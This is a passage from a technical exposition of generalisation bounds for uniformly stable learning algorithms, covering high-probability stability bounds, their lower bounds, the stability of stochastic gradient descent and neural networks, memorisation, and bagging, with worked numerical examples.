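Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound uses McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality. If replacing any one of n independent inputs changes a quantity by at most c, the quantity exceeds its mean by more than c√(n log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Replacing one training example changes the risk by at most γ and the empirical risk by at most γ + M/n, where M/n accounts for the replaced example's own loss. The difference between the two risks therefore changes by at most c = 2γ + M/n, and the stability error is at most of order γ√(n log(1/δ)).

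This is good enough when γ is of order 1/n. But regularised ERM with λ = 1/√n has γ of order 1/√n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows.

In 2018 Feldman and Vondrak reduced the stability term to √(Mγ log(1/δ)). Their proof uses an idea from differential privacy, a theory of algorithms whose output depends very little on any one person's data. The proof considers running the algorithm on many independent samples and using a stable rule to select a run with nearly the largest gap. This whole procedure is stable, so the selected run's expected gap is small. Large gaps must therefore be rare, because otherwise the largest of many gaps would be large on average.

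*High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same bound. The gap on the full sample is the average of the gaps on random subsets of m examples. With the other n − m examples held fixed, the predictor is a γ-stable function of these m, so the bounded differences inequality bounds the gap on each subset by γ√m + M/√m, up to a factor of √log(1/δ). The best choice is m = M/γ, which gives 2√(Mγ). For γ = 0.01 and M = 1, each subset has 100 examples, however large the sample is.

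To prove its stronger main result, that paper alternates this step with a second one, which subtracts the mean of the loss function and truncates the remainder to a smaller range. Stability keeps the truncation error small. The procedure takes about log n rounds, and the stability term becomes γ log n log(n/δ). The new bound settled a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about regularised ERM with convex losses over a ball. With λ = log n/√n, the method's risk exceeds the best achievable by at most order log(n/δ)/√n with probability 1 − δ, whereas the 2018 bound gave only a rate of n^(−1/3).

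In 2020 Olivier Bousquet, Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy improved the term to γ log n log(1/δ) and asked whether the factor log n was necessary. In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed it in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

### The proof without log n

The proof starts from a 2020 reduction. For each i, let gᵢ be the risk of the predictor retrained with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, minus its loss at zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. With the other examples fixed, gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ, because the predictor was trained without zᵢ. Changing any other example changes gᵢ by at most 2γ. The average of g₁, …, gₙ differs from the true gap by at most 2γ, so it is enough to bound the sum of the gᵢ.

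The bounds are on the p-norm ‖X‖_p = (E|X|^p)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e‖X‖_p with probability at most e^(−p), which equals δ when p = log(1/δ). A p-norm that grows like p therefore gives a bound that grows like log(1/δ), and one that grows like √p gives a bound that grows like √(log(1/δ)).

The first step, double centring, subtracts from each gᵢ its average given zᵢ alone. These averages are independent and bounded by M, and contribute at most M√(2p/n) to the norm of the gap. The remainders hᵢ average to zero given zᵢ alone, and also given all the examples except zᵢ. In the coin-flip example, with flips written as signs εᵢ = ±1, the gap 2(ȳ − ½)² equals 1/(2n) plus the sum of the products εᵢεⱼ over i ≠ j, divided by 2n². Each product is doubly centred because it averages to zero given either sign alone.

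The second step treats the case in which every example is a fair random sign, so that a sample is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Here hᵢ = εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other signs. Elementary inequalities reduce the problem to showing that

E ∏ᵢ (1 + εᵢaᵢ(ε))

stays bounded as n grows, where aᵢ is a small multiple of qᵢ. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen recognised this expectation as the expected number of fixed points of a random map. Draw numbers U₁, …, Uₙ uniformly from [−1, 1]. The map sends a sign vector x to the vector whose i-th sign is +1 if Uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise. A given x is a fixed point with probability ∏ᵢ (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2, and adding these probabilities over all 2ⁿ vectors gives the expectation above.

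It remains to bound the expected number of pairs of fixed points. If x and y are both fixed points and differ in s signs, then s of the numbers Uᵢ must lie in the narrow intervals between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y), whose lengths are at most of order s/n. This is so unlikely that, for every n, the expected number of ordered pairs of distinct fixed points is at most 1.69 times the expected number of fixed points. The number N of fixed points always satisfies N ≤ 1 + N(N − 1)/2, so E[N] ≤ 1 + 0.845 E[N], which gives E[N] < 6.5. The 2020 proof instead divided the examples into nested blocks and added up the errors from about log₂ n levels, which produced its extra factor.

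The third step transfers the estimate to arbitrary distributions. Draw a second, independent sample and pair each zᵢ with its counterpart zᵢ′. For each pair, flip a fair coin to decide which member to use. This leaves the distribution of the sample unchanged, and once the pairs are fixed, the sample depends only on n random signs, so the estimate for the cube applies. Fixing the pairs can upset one of the two centring conditions, but bounded differences shows that the correction is again of order pγ. The final result is

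‖gap‖_p ≤ 33pγ + M√(2p/n) for every p ≥ 2.

### The bounds at n = 10,000

The support vector machine and bounded classification loss from the previous section give realistic values of γ = 0.01 and M = 1 when n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and the width is w = 1. The table shows the five stability terms for these values and δ = 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

| Year | Source | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
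| 2002 | Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.15 |
| 2018 | Feldman and Vondrak | √(Mγ log(1/δ)) | 0.21 |
| 2019 | Feldman and Vondrák | γ log n log(n/δ) | 1.27 |
| 2020 | Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | γ log n log(1/δ) | 0.42 |
| 2026 | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ log(1/δ) | 0.046 |

The sampling term M√(log(1/δ)/n) is 0.021. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the 2002 and 2019 terms are useless here. The 2019 term has a better rate than the 2018 term, but at this n and δ it is smaller only if γ is below about 0.0003.

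With the true constants, the 2026 bound is useless here as well. The bound on the norm is 0.66 + 0.02 = 0.68 for p = 2 and exceeds 1 from about p = 3. The paper's explicit tail bound is e times the moment bound, whose stability term is 33γ log(e²/δ), and comes to about 6.0. The stability term does not depend on n, so more data would not help unless γ also fell. At δ = 0.01, even with unlimited data, the tail bound is below 1 only if γ is below 0.0017.

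An older result gives a smaller bound here. Feldman and Vondrak also proved that, for losses in [0,1], the mean square of the gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n, which is 0.0018 in this example. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the gap by √(0.0018/0.01), or 0.42, with probability 0.99. This bound grows like 1/√δ as δ shrinks, so the logarithmic bound eventually becomes smaller, but with the present constants only when δ is around 0.00001.

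### A matching lower bound

The γ log(1/δ) term might be improvable by more than a constant. The factor γ is necessary because the expected gap can be of order γ, but the logarithm might not be. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed a γ-stable algorithm whose gap is at least γ/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. The algorithm memorises the training inputs, lowering its loss by about γ on each of them but not on new inputs. There are so many possible inputs that the training sample probably contains no repeats. Because the probability is a constant, this result does not establish how the gap grows as δ shrinks.

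The coin-flip example suggests how to obtain the logarithm. Let T be the sum of n random signs, and let the algorithm shift its prediction by γT. The gap is then of order γT²/n. With probability about e^(−p), T is of order √(np), so the gap is of order γp. But the shift is then of order γ√(np), which exceeds M once p is larger than M²/(γ²n). The term γp exceeds the sampling term M√(p/n) only beyond this same threshold, so capping the shift at M removes the γp gap in the only part of the tail where it matters.

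*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026), also from August, solves this problem with a rare feature instead of a large shift. Each example has an enormous number of independent random signs, called features. A feature's score is the sum of its signs over the training sample. A score of n/4, meaning the feature is positive in five eighths of the examples, is exponentially unlikely for any one feature. The paper sets the number of features so that exactly one reaches this score with probability a little above e^(−p/2).

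The algorithm gives every feature a weight, which is zero until the feature's score is within about p/8 of n/4 and then rises by γ/2 per unit of score, up to a cap of γp/16. Replacing one example changes each score by at most 2, so no weight changes by more than γ, however many features there are. The loss depends on the largest weighted feature value, in a symmetrised form whose average over fresh examples is always zero. The maximum changes by no more than the entry that changes most, so the algorithm remains stable.

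When one feature reaches the threshold, its weight is γp/16. On fresh examples the feature is positive half the time and does not affect the risk. In the training sample it is positive five eighths of the time, so it lowers the empirical risk by order γp. Any single prediction also shifts by only order γp, which stays within the loss bound, because the weights do not change with ordinary fluctuations in the scores.

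Features with caps at geometrically increasing sizes make the same construction work for all p at once, and a further random sign in the loss supplies the sampling error. The result is a single learning problem in which, for every p from 1 up to a constant times n, the gap is at least a constant times

min{M, γp + M√(p/n)}

with probability at least e^(−p). The upper bound has the same form, so the worst-case tail of a uniformly stable algorithm is now known up to constants. In November *Algorithmic Stability I* gave a second construction, which needs only pairwise independent features. It has at most 2ⁿ possible examples, works for every n and every p ≥ 1, and has the explicit constant 1/256.

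The constants still leave a wide range for the worst-case gap. For n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, it is at most 0.42 by Chebyshev's inequality. It is at least about 0.012, because always predicting the same outcome for fair coin flips already gives a gap at least that large in one sample out of a hundred.

The stability term is larger than the sampling term only if p exceeds M²/(γ²n). For the support vector machine above, this threshold is 1, so the stability term is larger at every useful confidence level. For the mean of n observations, γ is close to 2/n and the threshold is about n/4, so the sampling term is larger in practice.

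Many analyses of training methods first establish a value of γ and then apply a general theorem that depends only on γ and M. Dewasurendra points out that any such theorem must retain the term γ log(1/δ), so a better guarantee for a particular method has to use another property, such as the curvature of the loss or the randomness of the algorithm. The lower bound relies on an algorithm that was designed to generalise badly and uses exponentially many features, so it does not imply that any practical method has such a heavy tail. Dewasurendra does not claim that other constructions would need as many features.

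### Gradients, random algorithms and unbounded losses

*Algorithmic Stability I* replaces the argument on the cube with one that works for vectors of any dimension, including infinite dimension. One application is to bound the difference between the gradients of the risk and the empirical risk at the point training reaches. This is useful in non-convex problems, where training may only make the gradient of the empirical risk small, and the gradient of the risk could still be large. If replacing one example changes the gradient of the loss at every test point by at most γ, the two gradients differ by at most order γ log(1/δ) plus a sampling term, whatever the number of parameters. Earlier bounds had an extra factor of log n.

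The sampling term also improves, because it now depends on the variance of the loss or gradient at a fresh example instead of its largest possible value. For a loss between 0 and M, the variance is at most M times the risk. If the risk and γ are both of order 1/n, the bound on the gap is of order log(1/δ)/n.

The theorem also allows a different sensitivity γⱼ for each position j in the sample, and uses the root mean square of the γⱼ in place of their maximum γ. For example, an algorithm that returns the first of 10,000 observations in [0,1] has γ₁ = 1 under absolute loss and γⱼ = 0 for every other position, so γ = 1 but the root mean square is 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

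For algorithms that make random choices, the vector consists of the losses under all possible random choices. The stability condition then compares neighbouring samples under the same random choices, and requires only that the root mean square of the change in loss is at most γ. For example, if an algorithm returns one of 10,000 observations picked at random, replacing the observation it picks can change the loss by as much as 1, but the root mean square change is again at most 0.01. Likewise, for all but a share δ of training samples, the bound holds for the root mean square of the gap over the random choices, but not necessarily for every individual run.

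All these results assume bounded losses or gradients. *Stability beyond bounded differences* (Lei et al., 2026) drops this assumption. According to Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, it allows the change caused by replacing an example to be random and unbounded, as long as the change has a finite p-th moment. The tail bound then has a polynomial part as well as an exponential one, so it grows like a power of 1/δ when δ is very small.

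### Faster rates for the excess risk

The excess risk, which is the risk of the returned predictor minus the best achievable risk, can be far smaller than the gap. For the mean under squared loss, the excess risk is (ȳ − μ)², which is at most log(2/δ)/(2n) with probability 1 − δ. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.00026, whereas the sampling term in the gap was 0.021.

This is because an unlucky sample distorts the empirical risks of the returned predictor and the best predictor in nearly the same way, so most of the distortion cancels when the two are compared. For predictions a and μ, the difference between their losses is (a − μ)(a + μ − 2y), which has variance 4V(a − μ)², where V is the variance of y. Since V is at most ¼, this variance is at most (a − μ)², the excess risk. The comparison therefore has less sampling noise when the returned predictor is closer to the best one.

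The general version of this property is the Bernstein condition, under which the variance of the difference in loss is at most b times the excess risk. If r is the excess risk of a stable ERM algorithm, the sampling error is of order √(b r log(1/δ)/n), and solving the resulting inequality for r gives

r ≤ constant × (γ + (M + b)/n) log(1/δ).

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy obtained this rate in 2021 with γ log n in place of γ, and *Algorithmic Stability I* removes the logarithm.

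The most important case is ERM with losses that are strongly convex with constant α and change by at most L times the distance the predictor moves. Its expected excess risk is at most of order L²/(αn). For bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ, Markov's inequality gives L²/(αnδ), the 2021 result gives L² log n log(1/δ)/(αn), and the new result gives L² log(1/δ)/(αn). With L = α = 1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and other constants set to 1, these bounds are 0.01, 0.0042 and 0.00046. The last bound requires neither smoothness nor a limit on the dimension.

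Still faster rates are possible when there is little noise. If the excess risk is at most a constant times the squared length of the risk's gradient, squaring the gradient bound gives a bound on the excess risk with a stability term of γ² log²(1/δ). At a fixed δ, the excess risk is then of order 1/n² if γ is of order 1/n and so are both the variance of the loss gradient at the best predictor and the length of the remaining empirical gradient. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that without a limit on the noise, this rate is impossible even for exact ERM with smooth, strongly convex losses.

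## Stability of stochastic gradient descent and neural networks

Every bound on the gap so far starts from a value of γ, and the values calculated above were for simple rules or exact minimisers of a penalised convex objective. Neural networks usually come from neither. People train them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from a parameter vector w₀ and at each step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on one training example z fastest:

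wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and ηₜ is the step size. The method either picks z at random or goes through the sample in a shuffled order. A pass is one run through the whole sample. The method stops after T steps, whether or not it has reached a minimum.

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds γ for the SGD run itself. Because SGD makes random choices, γ here limits the change in expected loss, where the expectation is over those choices. The argument that swaps a training example with a fresh one still works, so γ bounds the expected generalization gap.

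### Two runs side by side

Suppose we run SGD from the same starting point on two neighbouring samples, and both runs visit the sample positions in the same random order. Let Dₜ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after t steps. If the loss changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, the final losses at any test point differ by at most L times the final distance, so a bound on the average final distance also bounds the average difference in loss.

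At each step, the two runs use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n. Such a step cannot push them apart if the loss is convex and β-smooth, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. To see this, let v and w be the two parameter vectors and g the difference between their gradients. After the step, the squared distance is

‖v − w‖² − 2η g·(v − w) + η²‖g‖².

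For a convex β-smooth loss, g·(v − w) is at least ‖g‖²/β, so the last two terms sum to at most zero when η ≤ 2/β.

With probability 1/n, the runs use the two examples that differ. Neither gradient is longer than L, so the distance grows by at most 2ηₜL. On average, then, each step adds at most 2Lηₜ/n to the distance, and adding up the steps gives

γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ.

For example, with L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and ten passes over the data, there are 10n steps and the step sizes add up to 0.1n, so γ is at most 0.2. The sample size cancels, so more data do not reduce the bound unless the step size or the number of passes falls. The bound is exact for the loss −zw, where w is a single number and z is 1 or −1. If two samples differ only in one position, where one has 1 and the other has −1, each visit to that position moves the two runs' values of w another 0.02 apart. After ten visits,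 the values differ by 0.2, and so do the losses at z = 1.

Smaller steps are more stable, but they may leave training unfinished. Hardt and colleagues balance the two effects for the average of all the parameter vectors along the run, which halves the stability bound. If the run starts within distance r of an empirical risk minimiser, the best constant step gives an expected risk within

(rL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T)

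of the expected minimum empirical risk, which is never more than the best achievable risk. With r = L = 1, n = 10,000 and ten passes, the step is about 0.0007 and the bound is 0.0145. A classical analysis gives 0.01 for a single pass, but it needs a fresh example at every step and so does not cover repeated passes.

If each loss is also strongly convex with constant α, a sufficiently small step on a shared example multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηα. The average distance then levels off at 2L/(αn) or less, because at that distance the shrinkage on shared examples balances the growth from the example that differs. This gives

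γ ≤ 2L²/(αn)

however long training continues. A penalty λ‖w‖² makes α at least 2λ, which turns the bound into L²/(λn), the same form as the bound for exact regularised ERM. (L must now include the slope of the penalty, so the parameters have to stay in a bounded region.)

### Non-convex losses

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so two runs that are close together near a local maximum can move away from it in opposite directions. For the loss −βw²/2, each step of size η multiplies the distance between the runs by 1 + ηβ, the largest factor possible for any β-smooth loss. With β = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, a small difference can grow by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 steps.

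Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by letting the steps shrink like c/t. Between steps t₀ and T, the distance can then grow only by a factor of about (T/t₀)^(βc), which is a power of T and not an exponential. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until they first meet the example that differs, which happens within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n. For a loss between 0 and 1,

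γ ≤ t₀/n + 2L²/(β(n − 1)) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

The best choice of t₀ gives a bound of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. With L = β = c = 1, n = 10,000 and ten passes, the bound is 0.09. With β = 9 it is 3.8, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. *Stability of SGD* (2021) gives matching upper and lower bounds that improve on this one over a wide range of T, also for steps that shrink like 1/t. Gradient descent on the whole sample uses the changed example from the first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable bound for it in the non-convex case.

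Training with step sizes of c/t is slow in practice, because the steps between step 1,000 and step 100,000 add up to only 4.6c. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image classifier with steps of order 1/t and of order 1/√t, and found that the 1/√t steps learned faster and reached higher accuracy. They then proved a stability bound that allows steps of order 1/√t.

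Their proof covers networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^H for some H. The predicted class then depends only on the direction of the weight vector w. A step of size η turns w as much as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would turn a vector of length 1. When H = 3 and ‖w‖ shrinks like 1/√t, a step of order 1/√t acts like a step of order 1/t, so the older argument applies.

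The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy and that the training loss stays above half the lowest achievable risk, with both the loss and the risk measured after scaling the weights to length 1. This excludes networks that fit their noisy training labels perfectly. Ma and colleagues point out that some such condition is unavoidable, because once the training loss falls below half the lowest achievable risk, the gap between risk and training loss is at least half the lowest achievable risk.

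### Losses with kinks

The hinge loss and the absolute loss have kinks, where the gradient jumps, so they are not smooth for any β. Suppose two runs on the loss |w| are at 0.001 and −0.001. A gradient step of size 0.01 takes them to −0.009 and 0.009, so their distance grows from 0.002 to 0.018 even though both used the same example. The runs can therefore move apart at any step, not only at the rare steps where their examples differ.

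Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that convexity still limits the damage. In the formula for the squared distance, the middle term is never positive when the loss is convex, so a step on a shared example adds at most 4η²L² to the squared distance. After T steps, this contributes at most 2ηL√T to the distance itself. With the steps where the examples differ, the average distance is at most

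2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n.

For L = 1, η = 0.01 and ten passes over 10,000 examples, this bound is 6.7, compared with 0.2 in the smooth case. If the parameters stay in a ball of radius 1, the bound of 6.7 is trivial, since no two points in the ball are more than 2 apart.

The √T term is necessary. Bassily and colleagues construct a convex loss in high dimension for which changing one example makes every step perpendicular to the current position, so the distance does grow like η√T. For a single pass with the usual step size of 1/√n, that distance is of constant order. The classical analysis still guarantees an excess risk of order 1/√n for the same method, so SGD, like the majority vote, can be accurate without being uniformly stable. With much smaller steps and much longer training, it is both. For n = 10,000, parameters in a ball of radius 1 and L = 1, this takes n² = 100 million steps of size 0.00000025.

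Computer arithmetic can have a similar effect. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) studies SGD that rounds the parameters to a grid after each step. Rounding does not push the runs apart when there is only one parameter, but it can when there are two. A gradient step may turn a difference of one grid unit in one parameter into half a unit in each, and rounding may then raise each half to a full unit, so the distance grows from 1 to 1.41 units. For smooth convex losses in more than one dimension, the worst-case γ can therefore grow like T² within the first pass instead of like T.

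### Training against perturbed inputs

Adversarial training is meant to make a predictor resist small malicious changes to its inputs. At each step, it replaces the training input x with the input within distance r of x that has the largest loss. A maximum of smooth losses can have kinks, so this method can be less stable than ordinary training on the same loss.

For example, suppose a predictor wx has the squared loss ½(wx − y)², with x = y = 1. For w near 0, the largest loss over inputs within r of x is ½(1 − w + r|w|)², which has a kink at w = 0. Its slope is −(1 + r) just to the left of 0 and −(1 − r) just to the right, so a step of size η moves two runs on either side of 0 2ηr apart. Under the original loss, the same step would bring them slightly closer together.

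Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, proved upper and lower bounds and concluded that these kinks make adversarial training less stable than ordinary training. They proposed adding noise to the run so that it rarely lands on a kink. Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, observed that even when two parameter vectors v and w almost coincide, their worst inputs can be up to 2r apart, so their gradients can differ by an amount proportional to r. Each step on a shared example can then increase the distance between v and w by order ηr, and T steps can increase it by order ηrT.

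Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation for robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test inputs falls late in training while accuracy on perturbed training inputs keeps rising. The bound grows with both r and T, which is consistent with that pattern and supports the common practice of stopping early. However, an upper bound on the gap cannot establish that instability causes the overfitting.

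### Distances between output distributions

The arguments so far compare two runs that make the same random choices, but the expected gap depends only on the distribution of the final parameters. Suppose training ends at 1 or −1, with probability 0.50 of ending at 1 on the sample S and 0.51 on its neighbour S′. Two runs that make the same random choices may still end at opposite points half the time, so they are 1 apart on average. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two output distributions is only 0.02, because a better coupling pairs all but 0.01 of the mass with mass at the same point.

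For a loss that changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives

|E[gap]| ≤ L · max W₁(output on S, output on S′),

where the maximum is over neighbouring samples. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bound the right-hand side by treating SGD as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. Changing one example changes the distribution after a single step by a distance of order η/n. If every later step multiplies the distance between distributions by at most some ρ < 1, the total after any number of steps is at most of order (η/n)(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = η/(n(1 − ρ)). For least squares and strongly convex losses this gives a bound of order 1/n that does not grow with T.

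For non-convex losses, the starting point may affect the chain forever, because the chain can get stuck in one valley of the loss. Zhu and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step, which can also protect privacy, as the next section explains. If the gradients pull distant parameter vectors together and the noise can move the parameters anywhere, the effect of the starting point fades, and the bound is again of order 1/n for any number of steps. But the constant can be enormous, because for Gaussian noise the guaranteed rate of fading contains a factor that can be exponentially small in 1/η².

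When no noise is added, they prove a bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance that also stays finite as T grows, but part of the bound, proportional to a measure of how far the loss is from convex, does not shrink as n grows. *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) extends the approach to momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and to noise with occasional very large jumps. It bounds the distance for an idealised process in continuous time, then shows that the error from taking separate steps does not accumulate.

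### How sensitive trained networks are

Hardt and colleagues also measured stability directly in three image classifiers and a language model. They replaced one random training example, retrained with the same random seed, and measured the distance between the two parameter vectors. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth, so the bounds were pessimistic. The distance and the generalization gap tended to rise together, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. When they placed the changed example at the very start of training, the distance grew much faster.

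*The Butterfly Effect* (Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dependence on timing. Extremely small changes to otherwise identical training runs reliably sent them towards different minima when made during an early, chaotic phase, but had much less effect when made later. One measure used was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two final parameter vectors. It helps to distinguish runs that reached different minima from runs that only drifted apart within the same low-loss region.

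Parameters can diverge without any change in the predictions. Swapping two hidden units of a network along with their connections changes the parameter vector but not the predictor, which is why Altıntaş and colleagues also compared networks after matching their units. Measuring predictions is therefore a better way to learn how much one example affects them than measuring parameters.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation on a large scale. They define the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a network predicts the example's label correctly when trained with it, minus the same probability when trained without it. Retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared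 the networks that had seen a given example with those that had not. Their error formula gives a standard error of at most about 0.05 for each estimate. They also trained 4,000 networks on each of two smaller image collections, CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a memorisation of at least 0.3. For each of these examples, there is a training set from which deleting the example lowers the chance of predicting its label correctly by at least 0.3, up to estimation error. Stability under deletion is therefore no better than 0.3 when the loss is classification error. Memorisation was much rarer on MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary little.

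Many of the memorised examples were useful. Removing all the memorised ImageNet examples lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct prediction on a particular test image by at least 0.15. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, and for 1,298 of them only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

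### Why accuracy can require memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) had predicted such pairs. The argument concerns data with a long tail, where many rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share of the distribution. Suppose a learner sees a single example of a rare kind, such as one species of bird photographed from an odd angle, and cannot infer its label from other kinds. The learner can either memorise the label or ignore the example.

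If the kind has a frequency of about 1/n, memorising the label lowers the risk by about 1/n. If it is a freak that will never recur, memorising gains nothing. A single example does not reveal which case applies, so the learner must weigh up the possibilities. A kind with frequency a appears exactly once among n examples with probability na(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging a over all kinds with these probabilities as weights gives

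τ = E[a²(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹],

which is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible by at least τ times the expected number of such single examples that it fails to fit.

For instance, suppose there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally likely classes, a learner that only guesses the labels of these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 7 percentage points (0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9). The lowest possible error in this problem is about 15%.

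Worst-case stability therefore limits accuracy. If deleting an example changes the expected classification error at any point by at most 0.1, the learner can predict the label of a single example correctly with probability at most 0.2, the chance of guessing it plus 0.1. It therefore misses at least 80% of the single examples and loses more than 6 points of accuracy. Memorisation can be necessary even when some labels are wrong, as long as the observed label of a single example is still the most likely one, although ignoring that label then reduces accuracy by less.

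The theorem assumes that the learner cannot infer the labels of one kind from other kinds, but real kinds usually share some features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang's measurements are clearer evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect, since their strongly linked pairs involve just under 3% of the ImageNet test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps by letting a model combine features from separate rare examples.

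### Whether stability explains generalisation

Deep networks can fit random labels, so no uniform stability bound on the classification error of the usual training methods can be useful. Feldman recalls that these methods reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even when its labels are random. With 1,000 classes, no predictor can be right on more than about 0.1% of fresh random labels, so the gap between training and test accuracy is about 0.9, and γ must be at least that large. Since the definition of uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution, the same γ applies when the labels are real.

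El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, further object that the non-convex bounds are typically trivial when the number of steps is far larger than n, which is when networks fit their training data perfectly. They add that most existing proofs require the parameters of the two runs to stay close, although very different parameters can give the same predictions.

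One response is to let the bound depend on the data. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) averages the change in the parameters over random samples and over which example is replaced, and uses the risks along the run in place of the constant L. It can do this because the gradient of a non-negative β-smooth loss has norm at most √(2βℓ) where the loss is ℓ. With β = 1 and a loss of 0.01, the norm is at most about 0.14, so replacing one example has little effect on the parameters if the run quickly reaches low losses. Losses stay high for longer with random labels, so the bound can be larger for them than for real labels.

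Another response is to compare predictions instead of parameters. El Harzli and colleagues study networks that fit every training label with the smallest possible weights, so their results do not depend on the number of training steps. They prove that such a network is stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer has nearly rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number. If that layer is not close to rank one, the network can be unstable, as they show with an example.

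This result assumes that the early layers are stable, which may not hold for networks that memorise. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network and kept the earlier layers fixed, they could no longer detect the memorised examples, which suggests that most memorisation happens before the last layer. The bound also multiplies the instability of the early layers by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. For ten layers with weight matrices of norm 2 and a stable first layer, the factor is at least about 500,000. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) also works with predictions, and separates cases in which stability is enough to explain a small gap from cases in which it provably is not.

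Feldman's argument suggests that a small gap between training and test accuracy may be the wrong thing to explain. The average memorisation of the training examples equals the expected gap, apart from the slight effect of training on n − 1 examples instead of n. A network with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy therefore has an average memorisation of about 0.2, and any valid bound on its gap must be at least 0.2. Such a network is useful despite its large gap because its test error is low.

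Low test error also depends on how well the network fits the training data. Hardt and colleagues claimed only that a model generalises if SGD reaches a low training error in few steps, and they left open how to find such models. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes the broader point that a small set of candidates can guarantee a small gap between training and test error, but no theory can also guarantee a low training error on a new problem without assuming something about that problem.

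## Making an algorithm stable and testing whether it is

Bounding γ usually requires a separate analysis for each algorithm, and for neural networks the bound is often trivial. Regularisation makes an algorithm stable, but the proof requires a convex loss. Researchers have therefore looked for procedures that make any algorithm stable, and for ways to test stability by running an algorithm without reading its code.

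### Bagging

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same base algorithm on many random samples of the data, called bags, and averages the predictions. In the version considered here, each bag contains m distinct examples out of n, so each example is in a fraction p = m/n of all possible bags.

Replacing a single example can reverse a majority vote among 51 ones and 50 zeros. If we take the majority vote in every bag of 51 examples and average the results, the same change only moves the average from 0.54 to 0.46, because a majority of one in the full sample gives only a slight advantage in a random half of it.

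Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a guarantee for every base algorithm whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. They call an algorithm stable at level (t, q) if, for every sample and every test point, at most a share q of the examples would each move the prediction by more than t if deleted. (They write ε and δ for t and q.) The average over all bags is stable at this level whenever

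q t² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

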